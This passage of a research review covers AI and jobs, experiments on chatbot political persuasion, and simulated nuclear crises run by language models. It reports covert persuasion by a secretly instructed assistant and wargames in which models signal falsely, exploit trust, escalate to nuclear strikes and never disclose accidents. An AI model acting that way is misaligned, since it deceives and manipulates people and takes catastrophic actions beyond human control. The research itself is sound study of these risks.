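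There is some evidence for each interpretation. According to Business Journal Daily, earlier work by Barış Kaymak of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Alexander Cline found that young graduates had been losing their advantage over high-school graduates in finding jobs since about 2000, long before generative AI. But among jobs that few graduates do, young people's employment also fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed, which poor college education cannot easily explain.

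The effect may also be smaller in the whole economy than in ADP's data. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the ADP sample fell by 13 percentage points in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the difference was only 2 points and could have been zero. The two results were close in professional, information and financial services, where both showed a gap of more than 20 points. They differed most in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau had changed how it weights the survey. A gap in office industries therefore looks better supported than the 19% figure for young workers in general.

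### Unemployment and job searches

Young graduates should be among the first to suffer if AI is replacing beginners. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the Current Population Survey to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. It focused on June, July and August, when new graduates look for work and the group's unemployment rate is usually almost two percentage points higher than during the rest of the year. The rate did not jump in summer 2026 compared with the previous four summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees.

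Official unemployment generally counts only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks. Fairlie and Wu therefore added graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching. The broader rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026. They found some evidence of a link between unemployment in 2026 and remote work.

Their result is compatible with the ADP study. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works as a waiter counts as employed in their data, while the ADP comparison shows one fewer young person in an exposed job. Their sample also excludes anyone who responded to a poor job market by staying in education. They found no significant increase, but the survey is small and could have missed a modest one.

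Workers from occupations exposed to AI seem to be spending longer out of work. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more in these occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing jobs faster than before.

AI exposure does not account for the whole slowdown in hiring. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), from the Richmond Fed, found that the chance of finding a job had fallen most among people with stable work histories in highly exposed occupations. But this group is too small to explain the national slowdown. Workers from less exposed occupations account for about half of the overall fall in job-finding since mid-2023.

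Studies that look for a broad effect mostly find little. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab examine whether the mix of occupations is changing, since large-scale automation by AI should reduce the number of people in the jobs most at risk. Their first report covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found a broadly stable labour market, according to Brookings. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that their analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment. This method is good at detecting a large upheaval, but it could easily miss a change among 22- to 25-year-olds, who make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

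The data on job advertisements are similarly mixed. Fortune (2026) reported in May that economists at the New York Fed had found little connection between overall AI exposure and falling numbers of advertisements. The report that Irwin and Brown describe found that, in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries where AI use is widespread, but almost unchanged in the economy as a whole. Advertisements may also be becoming a less reliable guide to hiring, because AI makes it easier for employers to post jobs they have little intention of filling.

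There is less evidence from outside the United States. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, appeared in 2025, before the American gap reached its current size.

### How weak hiring can hide from the unemployment rate

The unemployment rate is the number of people looking for work divided by the number who are either working or looking. Suppose 960 people have jobs and 40 are looking, so the rate is 4%. Ten students then finish college, and employers hire none of them. If all ten start looking for work, the rate rises to 50 out of 1,010, or about 5%. If they enrol in another course or put off their search, it stays at 4%. If ten of the original 40 also stop looking, the rate falls to 30 out of 990, or about 3%, although nobody has found a job.

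Lower employment among young workers in AI-exposed occupations seems to come mainly from difficulty getting hired. The Dallas Fed attributes most of it to fewer people moving straight into jobs from outside the workforce, as new graduates often do. It attributes less to layoffs and to slower job finding among people already counted as unemployed. Kaymak puts more weight on slow job searches.

Unemployment can be low even when hiring is weak. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to the Associated Press' *US hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell from 4.1% to 4.0% because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, adds that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year and that hourly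 wages had risen by 3%, less than the inflation rate of 3.7%.

AI is not the obvious explanation for these figures. Hotels, restaurants and bars cut more than 26,000 jobs and government agencies cut 12,000, while the boom in AI investment helped factories and builders add 21,000. Immigration has also slowed so much that the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) quotes the economist Dean Baker, who thinks the recent average of 47,000 a month is enough.

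A single month's figures are unreliable. The government first reported a gain of 165,000 jobs in October, then cut its combined estimate for September and October by 78,000. Employers have added about 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, compared with 9,700 a month in 2025 and 166,000 a month in 2023 and 2024. If AI were the main influence on total hiring, the recovery in 2026 would be surprising, because the technology improved over the same period.

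### Amodei's forecast and McCrory's assessment

The best-known forecast of AI job losses came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces how his emphasis has since changed. In January 2026 Amodei warned of a lasting underclass of unemployed or very low-paid people. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people could concentrate on the remaining 10% and become far more productive. A month later he said that large and lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology.

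In July 2026, Peter McCrory, who leads Anthropic's economics team, said he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers. He pointed out that there is no occupation in which Claude handles every task, and that complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its mistakes.

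McCrory and Kaymak reach different conclusions about unemployment in exposed jobs, perhaps because they define exposure differently. McCrory looks at what people already use Claude to automate, while Kaymak looks at what AI can do. McCrory's measure should be closer to what AI is actually replacing, but it covers only one company's product. McCrory and Amodei both work for that company, which has an interest in how the public sees its effect on jobs.

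The fastest version of Amodei's forecast did not come true. His one-year mark passed in May 2026, and unemployment in November was less than half his lower figure. The five-year mark is May 2030, so Lichtenberg's headline, which calls him wrong, is premature. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs is a rough proxy for the jobs he meant, and it has fallen by about 3% a year since November 2022. To reach half its 2022 level by May 2030, it would have to fall by about 14% a year from now on.

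### More capable systems

These studies measure how employers responded to the AI available at the time, and most of their data come from years when AI was much weaker than it is now. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may be the first year in which firms used AI widely enough to affect graduates noticeably. They quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do any of the jobs that firms were cutting. If he is right, something else caused most of the decline so far, and the data include only a few months in which AI could have replaced many people.

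Extending the current trend would not show what happens if AI learns to do the tasks that still need people. In Restrepo's model, pay in an occupation can hold up for years, then drop suddenly when its last task is automated. Employment could follow the same pattern.

Comparing occupations would also fail to reveal job losses if AI could do nearly everything, because the method uses jobs that AI can't do as a benchmark. If AI cut employment by 20% in every occupation, researchers would find no difference in job losses between more and less exposed occupations. Economists would then have to look at total employment, wages and the share of adults in work, where the effects of AI are much harder to separate from those of recessions, ageing and immigration.

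## Experiments on whether AI can change political views

The evidence on whether AI can change political views is much cleaner than the evidence on how it affects jobs, because researchers can randomly assign people to discuss politics with a chatbot but cannot randomly assign AI to occupations. A single conversation about a policy often moves people's views by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, and AI is more persuasive than skilled human persuaders in the same setting. However, most of the shift disappears within months, and people seldom have such conversations when they use chatbots for their own purposes.

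### How the experiments work

In the standard design, participants rate their support for a policy, have a text conversation, and then rate the policy again. A computer randomly assigns each person either to an AI instructed to change their mind or to a control conversation, usually with an AI about something non-political. The control group shows how much answers change for other reasons, such as having thought about the question for longer. If average support rises from 40 to 53 among people who talked to the persuading AI and from 40 to 41 in the control group, the effect of persuasion is 12 points.

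A 12-point shift in an average rating could mean that everyone moved by 12 points or that one person in five moved by 60, so it does not show that 12% of people changed sides. Researchers often use "percentage points" both for shifts in an average rating and for shifts in the share of people who support something, but only the second can translate directly into votes.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

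Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with the best human persuaders they could recruit. They ran four preregistered experiments, filing their plans before collecting the data. In 18,978 conversations, AI and human persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The experts could research the issues in advance and compete for bonuses of £1,000.

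The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. In the first two, AI moved people's views by an average of 13.9 points compared with the control group, about 6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The researchers also slowed some of the AI systems and limited the length of their messages.

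| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points smaller |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points smaller |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points smaller |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | |

Coached debaters were as persuasive as an AI that could write no faster than they could, but less persuasive than an unrestricted one. The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' persuasiveness. Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

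This is good evidence that AI persuades better than people by supplying more material, although the restriction changed speed and length together, so it cannot show which matters more. The rules may also have exaggerated the gap, because human persuaders could not paste in text or start typing before their partner had replied. A real campaign worker could keep a file of prepared answers.

For the third experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than AI did. In the fourth, canvassers from the same firm and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average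 donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The money was real, but the stakes were low, and the canvassers had to type to strangers instead of speaking.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again. Among people who answered the policy questions a second time, typically ten months after their conversation, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When people in the donation experiment received another £1 four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

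### From opinions to actions

An earlier study by some of the same researchers suggests that changing people's minds and getting them to act are different skills. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to discuss one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and child poverty. Participants counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website and submitted the form. A conversation with a persuading AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

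The versions of AI that changed attitudes most differed from those that produced the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation. The correlation between their effects on support for the petition and on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, it was 0.18. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. The AI got the most signatures when it could choose freely among techniques such as appealing to emotion, asking for a series of small commitments, and planning exactly when and how to act.

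These correlations are less conclusive than they look. Every strategy in the second experiment raised signing by 16 to 24 points, which left little variation for attitudes to predict, and eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The evidence on who responds is clearer. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. An AI could therefore affect politics without changing anyone's opinion, by getting people who already agree to act. However, signing a petition takes only a minute, and the study did not test whether AI can get people to do something more demanding.

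### What makes AI persuasive

The most detailed study of why some AI systems persuade better than others is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which appeared in *Science* and covers about 91,000 persuasive conversations on 707 British political issues. It found that how developers trained a model and what they told it to do mattered more than two commonly feared factors, the model's size and the tailoring of arguments to people's personalities. Instructions raised persuasiveness by up to 27%, and extra training by up to 51%.

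In one training method, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive each one would be. At every turn, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies, and the second model picked the one it rated most likely to persuade. This made a small model that anyone can download at least as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. A group with little money could therefore build a capable persuader and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. But companies keep their best training methods secret. A later version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a bigger gain than the researchers would expect from making a model ten times larger.

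*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailoring messages to the individual gave no clear advantage over a generic message. It found no clear advantage from interaction either, whereas the *Science* study found conversations significantly more persuasive than a single written message. The *Science* study is the better guide on that point because it was much larger.

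As in the contest with debaters, the AI systems that made the most factual claims were the most persuasive, but they were also less accurate. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the researchers told the later version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 claims per conversation, compared with the usual 6, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with the usual 16%.

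Falsehood itself does not seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. In the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, a senior author of the study, said, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A plausible explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of good ones.

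This gives a campaign no reason to prefer lies and little reason to avoid them. In the debaters study, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt the persuader had made things up. Some of the AI models in that study were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Whether people come away better informed or misled therefore depends mostly on the company or campaign running the system.

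### Covert persuasion in everyday use

All these experiments paid people to discuss an issue the researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot's owner can quietly influence people who use it for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and image features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

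The researchers secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The assistant could raise the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and then only once per conversation, in one or two sentences. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks. At the end, people in one of those two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on basic income.

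Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the true effect could have been zero. One open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader index of three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, a roughly tenfold difference. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.)

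Part of the difference arises because the covert group received little persuasion. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. The researchers had increased exposure by adding economic news and suggested topics to the home screen after they saw how rarely basic income came up. The covert instruction led to a 51-percentage-point increase in the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people who received the persuasion, which is twice the average effect but a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

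Differences in attention probably explain much of the rest. Somebody who wants help with a household budget may barely notice a sentence about basic income. Sentences that named the policy had a median total of 54 words per conversation in the covert group and 212 in the open group, where the policy was also the whole subject. Repeating a weak message did not seem to help. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the assistant the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those expected to give it the fewest, but their views did not change more.

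The two effects also had different amounts of time to fade. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation straight after it ended, whereas some people in the covert group had last heard about basic income weeks earlier. The covert effect was almost three times as large among people who had given the assistant an opening within the previous 24 hours. These people may have differed from the others in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the effect fades.

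Velez and colleagues had planned to measure attitudes again four weeks later but cancelled that survey because the covert effect was so small. Their study therefore does not show how much of the 21-point shift would have lasted. If it faded as much as the effects in the debaters study, about 3 points would remain after ten months, which is much closer to the covert result.

Both groups heard about the same policy, so the topic cannot explain the gap, but it does affect how far the result applies to other issues. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it comes up naturally when people talk about money. Only 0.3% of conversations on the platform were about immigration, and 0.04% were about abortion. A chatbot would have fewer chances to bring up those subjects and would probably meet more resistance.

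A company could change users' views more by training a model to persuade, instead of just adding an instruction, or by raising politics more often, but users would be more likely to notice. Even the subtler version used in the experiment made people slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, although they did not send noticeably fewer messages during the experiment. Outsiders could also detect this kind of influence by regularly asking the company's chatbot the same questions and checking whether the answers change.

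### From effect size to vote share

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues point out that a voter must receive a message before accepting it, and that most experiments measure only acceptance. A rough estimate of the effect on an election needs both:

change in vote share = share of voters reached × change in support among those reached

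Imagine an election with a million voters in which Party A trails Party B by 49.5% to 50.5%, or 10,000 votes. Party A gets 5% of voters, or 50,000 people, to talk to its chatbot. Suppose this raises its support among them by 5 percentage points, about the effect that Chen and colleagues found on support for an immigration policy five weeks after a conversation. Party A then gains 2,500 votes, or 0.25 percentage points. If all those votes come from Party B, the gap narrows by 5,000, and Party A still loses. It would have to get 10% of voters to use the chatbot to tie.

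The table applies the formula to other cases, using effects from the experiments and, except in the first row, invented figures for reach.

| Case | Share of voters reached | Change in support among them | Change in vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who respond to an online advert for a chatbot | 0.9% | 5 points | 0.04 points |
| One voter in 20 has a conversation weeks before the election | 5% | 5 points | 0.25 points |
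| One voter in 20 has a conversation just before voting | 5% | 21 points | 1.05 points |
| Half of voters use a chatbot that covertly argues for one side | 50% | 1 point | 0.5 points |

The last case shows why a small effect can matter. If half the electorate uses a company's chatbot, a 1-point effect could gain the company more votes than a campaign could gain from much more persuasive conversations with a few people. But the 1-point estimate is uncertain, and it comes from an issue on which people's views are easy to change.

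The table also assumes that people change their vote as readily as their view of a policy. The evidence on candidates is mixed. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2025, chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points, and about one person in ten changed their answer when asked how they would vote that day. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because people already had firm views about two famous candidates.

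Reach usually limits a chatbot's effect more than persuasiveness does. Chen and colleagues showed 8,253 people an online advert that offered $1 for talking to a chatbot, and got 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages (the 0.9% in the table). At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the broader argument that popular online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one.

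Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for conventional video adverts. This comparison depends almost entirely on their assumption that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in their experiment, while adverts would have only 1% of their experimental effect. That was the lowest figure given by any of the 12 experts they consulted. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot.

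Their chatbots were also weaker than current ones. They were only about as persuasive as campaign videos, and they typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, about as many as the AI systems that beat the debaters wrote in a single message. A more persuasive chatbot would lower the cost per vote, but it would still have to get people to start talking to it.

### Rival messages, unwilling listeners and officials

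Each participant in these experiments heard only one side, so the results probably overstate how much a party would gain in an election, where voters hear from both. If both parties use equally good AI, their effects might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could then shift to the companies that supply the AI, since they decide which positions their models will argue for. A party with better access to AI than its rival would have an advantage.

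The experiments also leave out people who never start a political conversation. Participants volunteered and were paid, unlike the targets of real influence campaigns. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. They expect people who do raise politics with a chatbot to be unusually interested in the subject, and such people tend to be the hardest to persuade. This could change if people come to rely on chatbots for news, or if AI systems start contacting voters instead of only responding to them.

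The experiments tested members of the public, so they provide little evidence about whether AI could mislead a minister or a general. Officials have advisers and expert knowledge, which might make them harder to persuade than somebody with no firm view on basic income. But an official who uses AI to prepare briefings already intends to read them, so getting the official's attention is much less of an obstacle. AI also might not have to persuade many people, as it would in an election, because a single official may have the authority to make the decision. An experiment on this risk would have to give officials slanted briefings on realistic decisions and measure how often they or their staff noticed.

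## Simulated crises in which AI models command states

No AI system has commanded a country in a crisis, and researchers cannot start real crises to test one. Nuclear crises are also too rare to provide much data, so researchers have AI models run simulated states and record their choices. In the most detailed of these simulations, at least one side nearly always escalated to nuclear strikes or threats against cities, and neither side ever offered a concession. However, the scoring rewarded whichever side escalated further, and similar models rarely chose to use nuclear weapons when other researchers asked them for a single decision.

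Escalation is an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict, or in the threats that go with it. In 1965 the strategist Herman Kahn described it as a ladder with 44 rungs, ending in all-out nuclear war. A ladder lets researchers place different acts, such as recalling an ambassador and bombing an airfield, on a single scale.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five language models in command of simulated states. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that eight AI "nation agents" spent 14 simulated days choosing from 27 options, from negotiating to starting a war. Every model escalated at first in every scenario, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. A few runs ended in nuclear use, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in when the models escalated.

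### Payne's nuclear game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

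Payne's ladder has 30 options. Complete surrender scores −95, returning all forces to their starting positions 0, a first nuclear strike on a military target 450, and an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities 1,000. The models received descriptions of the options but not the scores.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intended move and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides decided at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the turn was over. A false signal therefore could not deceive the rival on that turn, but it could affect what the rival believed later.

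Any action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of going wrong, in which case the computer moved it one to three rungs up the escalation ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores. A large enough lead ended the game. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, while 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won.

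### A turn close to the deadline

On turn 19 of one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 was losing to Gemini. Under the scenario, defeat would destroy GPT-5.2's government. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was behind on "the only victory metric (territory)" and predicted that Gemini would expand its nuclear strikes.

Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack, which scores 100. This prediction had some basis, because on the previous turn GPT-5.2 had signalled a nuclear threat (350) but launched only a conventional offensive (80).

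This time GPT-5.2 both signalled and chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes (725), which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then moved the action up three rungs to 1,000, an attack on the capital and population centres, and GPT-5.2 won the game.

### Deception, nuclear use and deadlines

The table shows how the three models differed. The wins exclude games that a model played against itself.

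| Model | Actions that roughly matched the signal | Games in which it reached 450 or higher | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at the lower levels of the ladder, but 60% to 70% of its more extreme actions went beyond what it had signalled. Payne interprets this as Claude deliberately building trust and then exploiting it. Part of the pattern results from the measure itself, though, because an action near the top of the ladder has few possible signals above it and many below. Gemini gave more direct evidence of intent in its written reasoning, where it described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool.

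In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side took an action that scored 450 or more. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, but the category also includes threats to destroy cities, which score 850 or 950 even without a strike. Fewer than 20 games may therefore have included an actual nuclear strike. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times by accident, and Claude never went above 850.

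Eight of the options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. When models de-escalated, they used less force but conceded nothing. After a rival took nuclear action of any kind, including threats, the models de-escalated only 25% of the time.

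The models also handled accidents badly. At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, although they were prompted to consider doing so. Rivals mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2 the most. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175, which means moving nuclear weapons forward, in open-ended games to 900 in games with deadlines. Anyone who tested it only in open-ended games would have concluded that it was too restrained. Payne suspects that OpenAI's safety training made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. He had no access to the training, so he could not check this.

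### Asking for one decision at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test with far more data. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers created versions with real countries in the decision-maker's role, and eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

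Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation responses, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so newer training cannot explain why it looks more cautious in this one.

Part of the difference arises because each game involves many decisions, about 31 on average in Payne's tournament. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include nuclear use. The decisions in a game are not independent, however, because each side responds to a rival that may already have escalated. A low rate of nuclear recommendations in single decisions is therefore only weak evidence that a long crisis would avoid nuclear use.

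The benchmark also shows that a single answer is unreliable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24% of escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an official who asked only once might get either a nuclear threat or a diplomatic note by chance.

The models' recommendations also differed by the country they were advising. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of these differences may reflect countries' actual nuclear policies.

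### How much the games prove

Twenty-one games is a small sample, especially since models often answer the same question differently. The evidence for GPT-5.2's reversal comes from 12 games. If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. The deadline games also used different scenarios with more frightening stories, so the deadline may not have caused the whole change.

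The scoring is a bigger problem, because a side that conceded lost ground to any rival that did not, and the game gave no credit for avoiding a war. In 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey, which left both better off than a nuclear war would have. Payne's game had no such outcome, because one side's gain was always the other's loss. A side could, however, win by launching an all-out nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed enemy, as long as the enemy did not do the same on that turn. This is close to the ruinous victory on points that Wiener warned about in 1960.

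Some prompts strongly encouraged escalation. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war only once, in a scenario where it was told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. But the rules and prompts did not fully determine the models' behavior. Claude began a game in the same scenario by returning its forces to their starting positions, and it still won. When GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns in a dispute over alliances, neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

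Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play under the same rules as the models, which makes their results harder to interpret. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when details of the scenario changed. This is some evidence that models escalate more readily than experts in a conventional crisis, but it doesn't show whether experts would have held back in Payne's game.

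The models may also have treated the exercise as fiction. Payne's two leaders closely resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev, and the briefing described the Khrushchev-like leader as unpredictable, so a model that boasted of its unpredictability may have been playing the part. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This suggests that the role did not dictate the behaviour, but it is not evidence that a model would behave the same way if it believed real people would die. Even a real war might not settle the matter, because a model that receives only text and data might have trouble telling a war from an exercise.

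All three of Payne's models have since been superseded, but later models can still be swayed by how a crisis is described. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested several of them, including Claude Opus 4.7, in a game about the sovereignty of Greenland. Every model recommended more coercion when the scenario presented acquiring the territory as a realistic prospect, including Opus 4.7, which escalated least overall. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. The exact rates in these studies are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would do, but the sensitivity to wording has appeared repeatedly.

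### Advising a commander and acting alone

AI could cause harm in a crisis by influencing a human commander who makes the final decision, or by acting on authority that a government has given it. Payne's game resembles the second case because the model's choice took effect without anyone's approval. The game cannot show whether a government would ever hand over that authority. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

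The benchmark is closer to an adviser's work, since the models recommended actions to a decision-maker. But no human received the recommendations, so the study cannot show whether anyone would have followed them. That depends on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested both tendencies in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 3.9% of trials, compared with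 9.0% for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high, because the number of trials suggests that it includes cases in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer and the participant had no reason to change it.

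Israeli military personnel were wary of AI in a more realistic test. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), by Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially if many civilians might die. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no sign of automation bias.

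That last result matters for language models, which can produce detailed reasons on request. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than people largely because it supplied more facts. Officers who hesitate over a recommendation given without reasons might be less cautious when a model can explain its advice and answer objections, whether or not the advice is sound.

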